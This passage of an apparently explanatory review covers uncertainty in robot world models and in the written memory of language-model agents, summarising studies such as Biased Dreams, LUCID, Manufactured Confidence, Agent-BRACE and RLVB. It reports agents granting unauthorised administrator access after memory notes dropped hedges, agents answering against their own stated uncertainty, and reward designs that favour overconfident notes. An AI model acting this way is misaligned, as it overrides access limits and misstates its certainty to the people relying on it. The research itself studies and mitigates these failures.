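The deterministic part is a memory that the network updates by a fixed rule. The random part is a draw from a distribution, which lets the model represent several possible next states. The agent draws $z_t$ from $q$ when it has a new observation $o_t$, and from $p$ when it imagines the future and has no observation. Training teaches the model to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward. It also penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and $p$, so that imagined states resemble those the agent would have inferred from real observations.

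Suppose the robot has heard one growl on the left and simulates listening again. An ideal model would store the first growl in $h_t$ and sample a second growl on the left in 74.5 percent of its simulated futures. Each latent rollout, a sequence of such predictions, follows one possible future, and the spread across many rollouts represents the uncertainty.

The policy receives $h_t$ and one draw of $z_t$. This is harmless if $h_t$ retains how likely each possibility is, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. The form of $z_t$'s distribution also matters. In the original version, it is a normal distribution with independent components, so it has a single peak. Later versions of Dreamer use a set of categorical variables, each of which can divide its probability between quite different outcomes.

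Wang and colleagues note that a policy trained on a world model's imagined rollouts can keep the model's biases even if it no longer consults the model when it acts.

### Rollouts that drift towards the familiar

Researchers often detect errors in a world model by measuring disagreement within an ensemble, because networks trained on plenty of relevant data tend to make similar predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works for long rollouts in Dreamer's world model.

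They trained the agent five times, from different random starting points, on each of four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah-like robot, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They then trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. They collected 50-step rollouts for each trained agent from 1,000 random starting states.

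For the main comparison, they picked each agent's ten starting states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest. To measure the model's error, they decoded the robot's physical state, such as its joint angles, from each latent state and compared it with the simulator's state after the same actions.

The error grew steadily during the rollouts, whether they began in familiar or unfamiliar states. In the unfamiliar cases, the disagreement started high but soon fell to about the level of the familiar cases, while the physical error remained larger. The normal and categorical versions of the model gave similar results. The paper plots these discrepancies but gives no numerical values, so the direction of the problem is clearer than its size.

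Berger and colleagues explain the pattern by an "attractor" effect, in which the model tends to predict a return to states that were common in its training data. For example, when a walking robot trips, the model may predict that it recovers, even though the same motor commands would make the real robot fall. Once the imagined robot is walking normally, all five networks agree about what comes next, because they were trained on plenty of normal walking. Their agreement shows that the next prediction is reliable if the imagined state is right, but not whether that state is right.

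The familiar states also tended to be rewarding, since a trained agent spends much of its time doing the task well. When Berger and colleagues replayed the actions in the simulator, the rewards were systematically lower than the model had predicted. The model's reward predictions were accurate when it could update its state from real observations. A policy trained on the optimistic rollouts could learn to prefer actions that succeed only in the model.

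### How strong the evidence for drift is

Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the attractor as observations rather than definitive findings. The evidence comes partly from plots of the best training run for each task, which reduce more than 200 dimensions to two. They attribute the effect to the architecture but leave a formal analysis of its causes to future work.

The choice of unfamiliar starting states may exaggerate the results. These states had the highest disagreement among thousands, and extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones, so some fall in disagreement was likely even without an attractor. This does not explain why the physical error stayed high after the disagreement had fallen.

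The reward comparison has a similar complication. In imagined experience like Dreamer's, the policy reacts to each imagined state. If the simulator only replays those actions, the policy cannot correct for small differences between the imagined and simulated states, and a hopping robot may fall over. Some of the reward gap could therefore arise even with a fairly good model, so the gap may overstate how far the agent would fall short of its predictions when it can see what is happening.

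An engineer can check a world model more directly with recorded episodes that were not in its training data. The engineer starts many rollouts from the same recorded state, feeds in the recorded actions, and measures how often the real outcome falls within the range that contains 90 percent of the predictions. If the outcome falls within that range about 90 percent of the time after one step but only 40 percent of the time after 50, the model is overconfident over long horizons, regardless of its ensemble's uncertainty estimate.

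### Too much randomness and too little doubt

Earlier experiments had found that the same type of model can also make the opposite error and overestimate aleatoric uncertainty. This happens because, during training, the model estimates each $z_t$ from observations up to time $t$ and ignores later ones, which might show that the estimate was wrong. In the two-door problem, the robot's estimate can swing from left to right as it hears more growls, although the tiger never moves. A model that learns to predict the next estimate may treat those swings as random movement in the world. Using later observations as well improved results on tasks where capturing aleatoric uncertainty mattered, and made little difference on standard tasks without randomness.

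The two findings are compatible. A model can add too much noise at each step while its ensemble shows too little uncertainty about whether the rollout has gone wrong. Increasing the predicted noise would make the first error worse without fixing the second.

Ensembles have worked better in models that directly predict physical quantities, such as joint angles and speeds. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, report that the members of these ensembles disagree strongly where their predictions are poor, so a rollout can be stopped when it enters such a region. The paper argues for methods that its authors helped develop, and two of those authors also worked on *Biased Dreams*.

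They also show how chance and ignorance can get mixed up in these models. The usual method picks one member of the ensemble at random for each step of a rollout. Suppose each of the networks predicts a position with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, but their means differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined variance is then

$$0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$$

This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22 metres, more than twice what any single network predicts. The policy would train in a world that looks more random than the real one. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore estimate the real randomness separately and use the disagreement to keep a running total of how much information the rollout has lost. They end the rollout when the total passes a limit. With this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of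 real driving.

A running total of disagreement might also help with latent rollouts, because it would still include the high values from the first few steps after later values had fallen. *Biased Dreams* tracks disagreement step by step, so it doesn't show whether a total would help. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) takes a related approach to robot safety. It adds epistemic uncertainty to the latent state and analyses which states could lead to danger, so a path that passes through a highly uncertain state can count as unsafe even if it later returns to familiar ones.

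### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

Instead of averaging over a model's predictions, a robot can plan for the worst outcome that is still plausible. The difficulty is deciding what counts as plausible in a latent space, where a small change in the numbers may correspond to something physically impossible. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, propose a method for this, which they call LUCID. In latent state $z$, the robot chooses

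$$a = \arg\min_{a}\; \max_{f' \in F(z,a)}\; \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f'}\,[J(z')]$$

Here $J$ is the cost of the next latent state $z'$, and $F(z,a)$ is the set of plausible predictions. For a prediction $f'$ to be in the set, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own prediction must be at most $\varepsilon$, and it must rarely lead to latent states unlike those in the training data.

The divergence depends on how certain the model is. If the model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting its mean by $\delta$ gives a divergence of $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the worst case can shift the mean by up to $2\sigma$, so larger shifts are allowed where the model is less certain.

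Seo and Bajcsy set $\varepsilon$ using conformal prediction, which derives error limits from held-out data. For each held-out trajectory, they find the largest divergence between the model's prediction and the state it inferred after seeing the next observation. They then choose $\varepsilon$ to cover nearly all of these values. With 1,000 trajectories and a permitted failure rate of 1 percent, $\varepsilon$ is about the tenth-largest value. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 99 percent chance of staying within the limit throughout.

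Planning for the worst case can be much more cautious than maximising expected utility. Suppose the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, so opening the right-hand door has an expected utility of 6.7. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the plausible set includes a prediction that the tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.73. Under that prediction, opening the door has an expected utility of about −71, so the robot leaves. It would open the door only if $\varepsilon$ were below about 0.04. The method therefore suits tasks where failure is unacceptable better than tasks where the agent must trade risks against rewards.

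### Results in simulation and on a robot

Seo and Bajcsy used LUCID mainly as a safety filter, which lets a policy act until its next action looks unsafe and then takes over. They compared it with filters that used the same world model but treated uncertainty differently.

In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a circular area while its steering randomly reversed, or while something pushed it off course. In another, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid from it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot could not observe them.

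| What the filter plans for | Car failures, reversed steering | Car failures, pushes | Block task success | Block task failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 11.4% | 21.8% | 45% | 54% |
| Worst of several samples | 6.1% | 3.4% | 46% | 50% |
| Average of the worst 10 percent of outcomes | 6.1% | 10.1% | 39% | 48% |
| Worst plausible prediction (LUCID) | 3.8% | 2.1% | 73% | 19% |

Without a filter, the policy in the block task succeeded 44 percent of the time and failed 54 percent, so planning for the average prediction gave almost no protection. Sampling, like using particles, can miss rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 5 percent chance of occurring, ten samples will all miss it about 60 percent of the time. LUCID instead searches for bad outcomes directly.

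LUCID's advantage was smaller with a different policy in the block task. It succeeded 63 percent of the time and failed 24 percent, compared with 55 percent success and 42 percent failure without a filter. Planning for the worst 10 percent of outcomes reduced failures to 19 percent, but only 13 percent of attempts succeeded.

Both conditions on the plausible set mattered. For the car that was pushed off course, the filter with the calibrated $\varepsilon$ flagged 2 percent of safe states as unsafe and missed 7 percent of unsafe states. Doubling $\varepsilon$ raised the false alarm rate to 73 percent, and halving it raised the miss rate to 27 percent. Without the requirement that latent states resemble the training data, the filter flagged 76 percent of safe states. In the block task, removing this requirement made the robot so cautious that it never succeeded.

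A filter can prevent failures without making an agent much more likely to complete the task. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical conditions each. Compared with using no filter, LUCID cut failures from 47 to 11 percent but raised successes only from 33 to 34 percent, so most of the avoided failures must have become unfinished attempts.

With the physical conditions fixed, the only remaining uncertainty came from the robot's limited view and the model's own errors. LUCID still raised the first policy's success rate to 81 percent, compared with 60 percent for a filter that planned for the average prediction and 43 percent for no filter. This result is the most relevant to an agent whose main problem is that it can't see the whole state.

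On a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. In a separate test, the robot considered eight possible action sequences at a time and used LUCID to pick one. Its success rate rose from 35 percent (7 of 20 trials) to 70 percent (14 of 20), but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time.

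Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their guarantee covers only conditions like those in the calibration data, and may weaken as the search for bad outcomes moves away from those conditions. On the real robot, they calibrated the filter with 50 trajectories. Even if the limit is set at the largest of the 50 values, it can only be guaranteed to cover about 98 percent of new trajectories.

The calibration also checks one prediction at a time, each starting from a state inferred from real observations, so it does not test the accuracy of a 50-step rollout, where Berger and colleagues found the problem. LUCID also searches for the worst case only among familiar latent states. If the model wrongly predicts that a tripping robot will recover, the search may be unable to reach the fall, especially if the training data contained few falls. Seo and Bajcsy recommend training on varied data that includes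 failures and rare outcomes, because LUCID cannot plan for an outcome that its world model has not learned to represent.

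## Keep uncertainty in the written memory of language model agents

World models store uncertainty as numbers, but language model agents often store it as text. In the simplest design, the model rereads the goal and every earlier action and observation before each step. This history grows with every step, and so does the computation needed to process it. The history must also fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Long before it fills the window, irrelevant details can distract the model. Developers therefore have the model replace the history with a summary and continue from that.

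*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites several that shorten the text in use by a factor of 3 to 10 without losing accuracy. But a language model usually decides what to keep, and its mistakes stay in the agent's memory permanently.

An agent can notice a missing fact relatively easily. In a test in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude worked from a summary that shortened 2,000 drug facts to about one thirty-seventh of their original length. Asked about 20 of the facts, it answered 8 correctly and admitted that it no longer had the other 12. But if a summary drops only the word "probably", the agent can still answer, and nothing in the summary shows that the answer is uncertain.

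### How "probably" disappears

Suppose an agent in a text adventure game needs a key to open a cellar. It learns from a letter that the cook leaves the key in the kitchen 70 percent of the time and in the study otherwise. When the key is in the kitchen, it is equally likely to be on the table or in a drawer. The table shows how two versions of the agent's notes change over three updates.

| New observation | Probability of kitchen | Notes that keep the uncertainty | Ordinary summary |
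|---|---|---|---|
| The cook's letter | 0.70 | The key is probably in the kitchen, but possibly in the study. | The key is probably in the kitchen. |
| The cellar door is locked | 0.70 | The same, and the cellar is locked. | The cellar is locked. The key is in the kitchen. |
| No key on the kitchen table | 0.54 | The key is in a kitchen drawer or in the study, with nearly even odds. | The key is in a kitchen drawer. |

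The first summary leaves out the study, and the second drops "probably" to save space. Finding the table empty should then make the agent less sure that the key is in the kitchen, because the kitchen's weight falls to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, only slightly more than the study's 0.3. But an agent that has only the ordinary summary has no record of any other place to look, so it concludes that the key must be in a drawer.

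If searching the drawers takes 10 steps and searching the study takes 2, the agent should try the study first. It would then need 2 + 0.54 × 10 = 7.4 steps on average to find the key, compared with 10 + 0.46 × 2 = 10.9 if it began with the drawers. The agent with the ordinary summary begins with the drawers, which would be right only if the probability that the key is in the kitchen were above 0.83. A note without probabilities, such as "in a drawer or in the study", would be enough here, because the study is also the better choice at even odds.

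### Agents act on the wording of their notes

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether stored memories lose their hedges and how agents then act on them. The memory products mem0 and LangMem extract facts from conversations and store them for later use. In every test, both turned a casual remark that Alice had been promoted into a flat statement that she had administrator access, while a store that kept the original sentences never did.

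Kwon then had five language models decide on Alice's requests for access, when she was allowed only to view files. Given the claim that her clearance "is admin", all five wrongly granted 81 percent of the requests. Given the claim that she was "probably" an admin, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 granted none, and the three older models granted 24 to 40 percent. The source of the claim made much less difference than the wording. However, most models treated "reportedly" like a flat statement, so some hedges have little effect even when they are kept.

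A fact can also go out of date. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but lost administrator access in a conversation that the memory never recorded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests using mem0's notes and 12 of 16 using LangMem's. When the correction came up in the same conversation, both products updated their notes and the model granted none.

Adding the tag "unverified" to mem0's notes reduced wrong approvals from 72 percent to between 28 and 52 percent, depending on the model. Telling the models not to trust the memory made them refer every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. The three models tested made no mistakes when they had a reliable directory to check against. These results come from small, artificial scenarios built by one independent researcher, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors happen in practice.

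### Give certainty its own field

If a summariser cuts "probably" as padding, storing the certainty separately may help. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, once with the qualification in parentheses and once with labelled fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. A model then compressed each version, along with seven other notes, to a total of 25 or 12 words.

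With Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30 percent of cases when it had its own field and in 14 percent when it was in parentheses. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56 and 41 percent. Lengthening the text in parentheses did not help. At the 25-word limit, Haiku turned 28 percent of the claims with parentheses into unqualified statements, compared with 11 percent of those with fields. It dropped about half of the claims with either format.

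Fields therefore help but do not solve the problem when space is very tight. In an earlier pilot, Kwon had a model restore missing qualifications before the notes were compressed. This changed none of the final results, because the model mostly added the qualifications in parentheses and the next summary left them out. A developer who controls the whole memory could use ordinary code to copy the certainty field, so that no model can delete it.

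### Memories without probabilities: ABBEL and PABU

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) splits each step into two calls to a language model. The first call updates a written belief using the last action and the new observation. The second chooses an action based only on the updated belief. Researchers can therefore check whether a bad action came from a bad written belief.

In tests with three models and five games, relying on notes reduced success by up to 58 percent compared with keeping the full history, though the gap varied widely. In many cases, the cause was an omission or error in a note, which the model then carried forward.

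In one game of Mastermind, DeepSeek R1 had to find the four-digit code 4518. Its note listed twelve possible codes, including the right one. It guessed 4517, and the feedback was that three digits were in the right place and the fourth was not in the code. Three of the twelve codes fit this feedback: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But the model misremembered the feedback on an earlier guess and kept only the last two. Its new note still listed more than one possible code but left out the correct one.

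ABBEL's notes are free text and can list several possibilities, as the Mastermind notes do, so Singh and colleagues go too far when they describe the notes as reducing the belief to a single most likely state. But ABBEL doesn't require the model to state how likely each possibility is.

Lidayan and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write better notes. In a game with a three-character combination lock, they rewarded notes that listed exactly the characters still possible in each position. The model then made 9.0 wrong guesses on average, compared with 10.8 when they rewarded only the outcome and 9.7 with the full history. Like separate beliefs about the two side lanes, such a list loses correlations between positions, such as the fact that the digit 2 must be in either the second or the third.

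*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model record its progress by noting which stage of the task it has reached, which actions it has tried at that stage and which past observations to keep. The paper describes this record as "not a probabilistic estimate over latent environment states". An observation that the agent keeps word for word may retain a hedge, but the method does not track how likely different possibilities are.

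This is enough for many tasks. On eight sets of tasks, PABU succeeded 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for the best earlier system trained on the same demonstrations. But most of the gain may have come from better training examples. In a separate test on household tasks, success rose from 48.5 to 84.5 percent when Jiang and colleagues improved the actions in the training data while keeping the full history. Switching to PABU's notes raised success to 90.0 percent and cut the text the model had to read by about half.

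### How Agent-BRACE writes and updates its beliefs

Agent-BRACE, Singh and colleagues' system of labelled notes, uses two language models that start as copies of the same small model. The belief model receives the goal, its previous notes and the latest observation, then writes new notes. The policy model receives the goal, the new notes and the latest observation, then chooses an action. Neither prompt includes the full history, so both stay about the same length throughout the task.

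Each line of the notes makes one claim, and the prompt tells the belief model when to use each of the seven labels.

| Label | When the belief model should use it |
|---|---|
| confirmed | The agent observed it this turn |
| almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it |
| probable | The goal or a strong pattern suggests it |
| possible | The agent has not looked, but has some reason to believe it |
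| unlikely | The agent has looked nearby and found no sign of it |
| doubtful | Some evidence contradicts it |
| unknown | There is no evidence |

At each update, the belief model should upgrade claims that the observation confirms and replace those that it contradicts. It must also record the agent's location, what the agent is carrying, its progress, the exits and any objects relevant to the goal. It must not write plans, since the policy handles planning.

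In one cooking game, the agent was in a pantry with a closed door to the south. Its notes listed the south exit as "possible" and the cookbook's location as "unknown". After the agent opened the door, the exit's label changed to "confirmed", and the cookbook's location stayed "unknown". But the labels did not always match the evidence. The notes also listed a shelf's contents as "unknown", although the agent had just read that the shelf was empty.

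### How the two models learn together

The belief model first learned the format from notes written by GPT-5.4 mini. Singh and colleagues then trained both models together with reinforcement learning on simple text adventure games. The policy receives 1 for completing a game and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward is

$$R = F \times \tfrac14\,(T + C + D + S)$$

- $F$ is zero if the notes break the required format, which cancels the whole reward.
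- $T$ measures how well the notes track new observations. If they include two of three new facts, and one of their ten claims is out of date, then $T$ = 2/3 × 9/10 = 0.6.
- $C$ is the share of checkable claims that are true and have a suitable label. True claims with a badly chosen label get half credit.
- $D$ is higher when the notes use the seven labels more evenly.
- $S$ rewards notes from games that the agent goes on to win, with a discount for later steps.

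A larger language model judges $T$ and $C$. For $C$, it can see the true state of the game.

Joint training rewards the belief model for recording what the policy needs, while the policy learns how to act on the labels. But two parts of the reward can discourage the belief model from recording uncertainty honestly. One is the correctness score, because the judge is told to count any false claim as wrong, whatever its label. Suppose the key is in a kitchen drawer with probability 0.54 and in the study with probability 0.46. Notes that list both places as "possible" contain one true claim and one false one, so they score 0.5 for correctness. Notes that list only the drawer would score 0.54 on average. The correctness score therefore slightly favours dropping the second possibility, and would favour it more strongly if the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3.

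The reward for varied labels has the opposite problem. If the agent has just seen everything relevant, it should label every claim "confirmed", but then $D$ is zero. A reward based on the exact posterior would avoid both problems, but we can compute that posterior only in sufficiently simple tasks.

When Singh and colleagues removed $T$ and $C$ for the larger of their two base models, average success fell from 79.3 to 75.3 percent, but success at cooking rose from 69.0 to 82.0 percent. The judge's scores therefore helped in some games and may have hurt in others.

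### Which ablations isolate the labels

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. The table shows average success on three types of game: quests, treasure hunts and cooking. The researchers trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, only on quests.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, seven labels | 72.8% | 79.3% |
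| Two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model rewarded only for winning | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Frozen belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summaries | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The full system beat plain summaries by 33.4 and 34.0 percentage points. Singh and colleagues attribute a similar gap in a related comparison to the labels. However, the summary version had no labels, did not have to list separate claims, and used a summariser that was not updated during reinforcement learning. The gap therefore combines the effects of labels, structure and training.

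The version with a frozen belief model is a closer comparison with the summary version, because only the policy learns in both. Its labelled claims beat plain summaries by 11.9 and 11.4 points, but that gain still includes the benefit of listing separate claims and always covering the same topics. Training the belief model together with the policy added another 21.5 and 22.6 points, so joint training may matter more than the format of the notes.

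The seven-label and two-label versions both use joint training and a list of claims. The extra labels added 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 14.0 for Qwen3-4B. With 200 test games of each type, each difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points if all results are independent, so only the larger gain clearly exceeds chance. Differences between training runs could add more uncertainty. The comparison measures the value of finer labels, since the two-label version can already record some uncertainty with "confirmed" and "unknown".

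Measuring the full effect of labels would require training the same system to write the same kinds of claims without labels. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes another approach for simple text games, which is to keep the belief fixed and vary only whether the agent can see it. Hand-written rules update the belief, and a language model can query the result in plain English without further training.

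Labels also don't help in every task. On cooking tasks with Qwen3-4B, Agent-BRACE succeeded 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for a policy trained without written beliefs and 69.5 percent for the untrained base model. In a separate set of household tasks, Agent-BRACE had the highest success rate, but only by 30.7 to 27.9 percent.

### Are the labels calibrated?

Singh and colleagues tested calibration by giving each label a probability, such as 1 for "confirmed", 0.75 for "probable" and 0.5 for "possible", and comparing these probabilities with the judge's verdicts on quest games with Qwen3-4B. The Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. Both figures are worse than the 0.25 that notes would score by giving every claim a probability of 50 percent, though Singh and colleagues write that the score stayed well below this chance level.

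The score is poor partly because the researchers treated "unknown" as a probability of zero, which means the claim is certainly false. But the belief model was told to use the label when it had no evidence. Claims with this label were in fact true 68 percent of the time early in an episode and 54 percent later. Scored as zero, the early claims have a Brier score of 0.68, but at a probability of 0.5 they would score 0.25. If a quarter of the early claims had this label, that change alone would lower the overall score by about 0.11. Some of these lines also have no clear truth value. For example, "the location of the cookbook is unknown" does not name a place that could be right or wrong.

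The fall from 0.40 to 0.28 does not show that the labels became better calibrated either, because the agent may just have seen more of the game. Over an episode, the share of claims labelled "confirmed" grew from 21 to 52 percent. These claims were true at least 95 percent of the time, so they scored 0.05 or less. If 31 percent of all claims moved from "unknown", which scored 0.68, to "confirmed", at 0.05, the overall score would fall by about 0.20 even if neither label became more accurate.

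The two most confident labels were reliable, with "almost certain" claims true at least 91 percent of the time. The main problem was that the other labels expressed too little confidence, which in these games mostly leads to extra steps. A policy trained on these labels may also learn how reliable each one is, and so learn to act on claims labelled "possible" if they usually turn out to be true. A person or another program reading the same notes would not know how often those claims are true.

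### Each sampled token is also a single guess

A language model can discard its uncertainty even within a single sentence. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, but the usual procedure then samples just one. If the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.7 and "study" 0.3 after "The key is in the", it will write "study" in 30 percent of runs, and the sentence will look as certain as if it had written "kitchen".

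Within a response, the model can still use its earlier activations, which may contain information about the alternative it didn't write down, but an agent that later rereads the text has only the words. Sampling does no harm if the model writes out the odds, as in "70 percent kitchen, 30 percent study", because the text then contains the distribution.

*Soft Thinking* (2025) proposes a way to avoid drawing a single token during reasoning. A model normally takes in each token $v$ as a list of numbers called its embedding, $e(v)$. This method instead feeds back the average of all the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

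$$\tilde e = \sum_v p(v)\,e(v)$$

In the example, the next input would be 0.7 times the embedding of "kitchen" plus 0.3 times that of "study". This is meant to let the model explore several lines of reasoning at once. The method needs no extra training, and the paper reports higher accuracy and shorter answers in mathematics and coding.

This average is a point estimate, like the mean position of the corridor obstacle, but it may lose less information, because the embeddings of a few tokens usually differ enough that one could recover their weights from the average. However, a model trained on single tokens may not be able to use such a mixture, since its response to the average may differ from the average of its responses to each token. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models to reason with these mixtures, notes that unfamiliar mixtures can make the reasoning degrade or become repetitive.

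*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) tested several models and found that they mostly followed the most probable token in the mixture. In the example, such a model would continue much as if it had read "kitchen", so the mixture would have almost the same effect as keeping the mode.

The proposed remedy is to add random noise to the log probabilities before computing the weights. With the right kind of noise, each token has the largest weight in the mixture as often as ordinary sampling would have picked it. Adding the noise improved results on eight reasoning benchmarks. If the models still follow the token with the largest weight, however, the gain comes from trying different possibilities in different runs, and each run is still based on a single guess.

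## Train the agent to wait, ask or act according to its uncertainty

An agent can write down that several answers are still possible and then pick one of them anyway. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in three models that work with both images and text. Before each action, the models wrote a line listing the answers they still considered possible. In one group of tasks, one model gave its final answer on 68 percent of the turns when its line listed several answers and the evidence did not yet settle the question.

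### How a reward for the right answer credits lucky guesses

In one of their tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cups one at a time and then names a cup, which ends the game. Suppose it has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3. The red cylinder is then under cup 2 or cup 4 with equal probability.

An outcome reward is given only for a correct final answer. An agent that guesses cup 4 and is right gets the same reward as one that looked first, apart from any small discount for time. Looking still gets a higher reward on average. If the reward shrinks by 2 percent with each step, guessing now is worth 0.5 and lifting another cup first is worth 0.98.

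An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a few games. Suppose it plays the same scene eight times, with the cylinder under cup 4, and always guesses after two lifts. It guesses cup 4 four times and wins, then guesses cup 2 four times and loses. Training then makes "cup 4" more likely and "cup 2" less likely, although the evidence for both was the same. Because the agent never tries a third lift, it can't learn from these games that one would have helped.

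GRPO, a common training method, compares games in this way and gives every step in a game the same credit. The agent learns nothing from a group in which it loses every game. In Sin and colleagues' experiments, 19 to 53 percent of groups still contained only losses after 50 updates.

Adding a judge that knows the hidden answer creates a similar problem. Like the judge in Agent-BRACE, it would score the unsupported claim "cup 4" above the accurate "cup 2 or cup 4".

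### Score each action against the exact posterior

Sin and colleagues' alternative, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), rewards each action according to the evidence the agent had when it chose it. Training has three steps:

1. The simulator computes the exact posterior, which is the correct belief given everything the agent has observed. Observations in these tasks contain no noise, so this means ruling out every answer that contradicts one.
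2. A program called the teacher compares the value of answering now with the value of gathering evidence. It looks ahead to what each action might reveal and how the agent could then answer.
3. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would have chosen the same action.

The teacher values an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, after the discount for time. In the cups example, answering now is worth ln 0.5 = −0.693. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 settles the question, so it is worth ln 0.98 = −0.020. The teacher divides the difference of 0.673 by a "temperature" of 0.1, which makes its preference sharper, and so answers with a probability of only about 0.0012. It would split that probability evenly between the two cups. The reward for answering "cup 4" is therefore

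$$\log\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{6.73}}\times\frac12\right) \approx -7.42$$

The reward for lifting either cup is almost 0. The guess scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is under cup 4, because the calculation uses only what the agent had seen.

The agent samples several turns from the same point in a game, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. This directly compares looking with guessing, given the same evidence. The agent's line of possible answers is not used to calculate the reward, but training adjusts that line along with the action that follows it.

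### Results for three models

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups and Minesweeper, and tested them on 756 new games. They also tested the models on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, an agent moves a small window over a large picture up to 35 times before choosing one of eight or ten answers. RoboQuest has ten tasks in simulated kitchens, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one. The table gives average accuracy for the three models, in percent.

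| Agent | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no belief line | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| Untrained, with belief line | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO), no belief line | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Outcome reward and a judge of stated beliefs | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| Teacher with the exact posterior | 97.5 | 100 | – |

RLVB agents outperformed untrained models that wrote no belief line in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. The average gain over untrained models that did write one was 13.3 points. The belief line also complicates the comparison with GRPO, because only the RLVB agents wrote it. Repeated training runs differed by up to 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall gain.

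### Better decisions from similar beliefs

Training most clearly changed when the agents answered. Sin and colleagues call the evidence sufficient once one answer has an exact posterior probability of at least 0.95. On turns with insufficient evidence and several answers still named, untrained models committed to an answer 3 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model and task. Trained models did so 0.1 to 2.2 percent of the time. On Pro-Worlds, almost all of the trained models' early answers of this kind came when they had run out of moves.

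Training did not consistently improve the agents' stated beliefs. On HiddenGames, the share of turns on which the stated belief named exactly the right set of answers rose by 12.5 points for one model, because fewer belief lines were unreadable, and fell by 2.9 and 5.8 points for the other two. On Pro-Worlds, the share fell for all three models. Trained agents spent more turns late in the game, in situations that untrained agents seldom reached. In situations that both reached, trained agents were less likely to settle on one answer too early.

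Nor did the trained agents answer more accurately with the same evidence. The researchers split the gain in accuracy into two parts, leaving out tasks in which they could not measure the evidence:

| Source of the gain (percentage points) | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering with more evidence | +26.7 | +15.8 | +31.8 |
| Accuracy at the same level of evidence | −8.5 | −2.8 | +0.3 |

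Each step also added about as much evidence as before. The agents gathered more only because they took more steps.

These results suggest that RLVB mainly fixes a policy that ignores the uncertainty it receives. A further experiment supports this. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-VL-4B only for the accuracy of its belief line, it scored 24.6 percent on HiddenGames, about the same as before training, and did worse than before on the other two benchmarks.

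Rewarding both the belief and the action was no better than rewarding the action alone, and on RoboQuest it lowered accuracy from 55.5 to 45.8 percent. The model relied too heavily on the belief it had written. On HiddenGames, when that belief named one answer but the evidence still allowed several, the model answered 95 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a model rewarded only for its actions.

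Agents that learn to gather enough evidence can still misread it. In a task about which button lights which lamp, the two Qwen3-VL models trained with RLVB often pressed enough buttons to determine the answer, but then answered correctly only 48 and 33 percent of the time.

### The need for a simulator

RLVB requires a simulator that specifies how likely each hidden answer is at the start and how likely each observation would be under each answer. Many games and puzzles meet this condition, but open-ended tasks do not. The belief line also only lists possible answers, so it cannot show that one is more likely than another.

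However, the trained agent does not need the posterior when it acts. The gains on RoboQuest, which has no exact posterior, suggest that an agent can learn in simple simulations when to stop, then apply this elsewhere.

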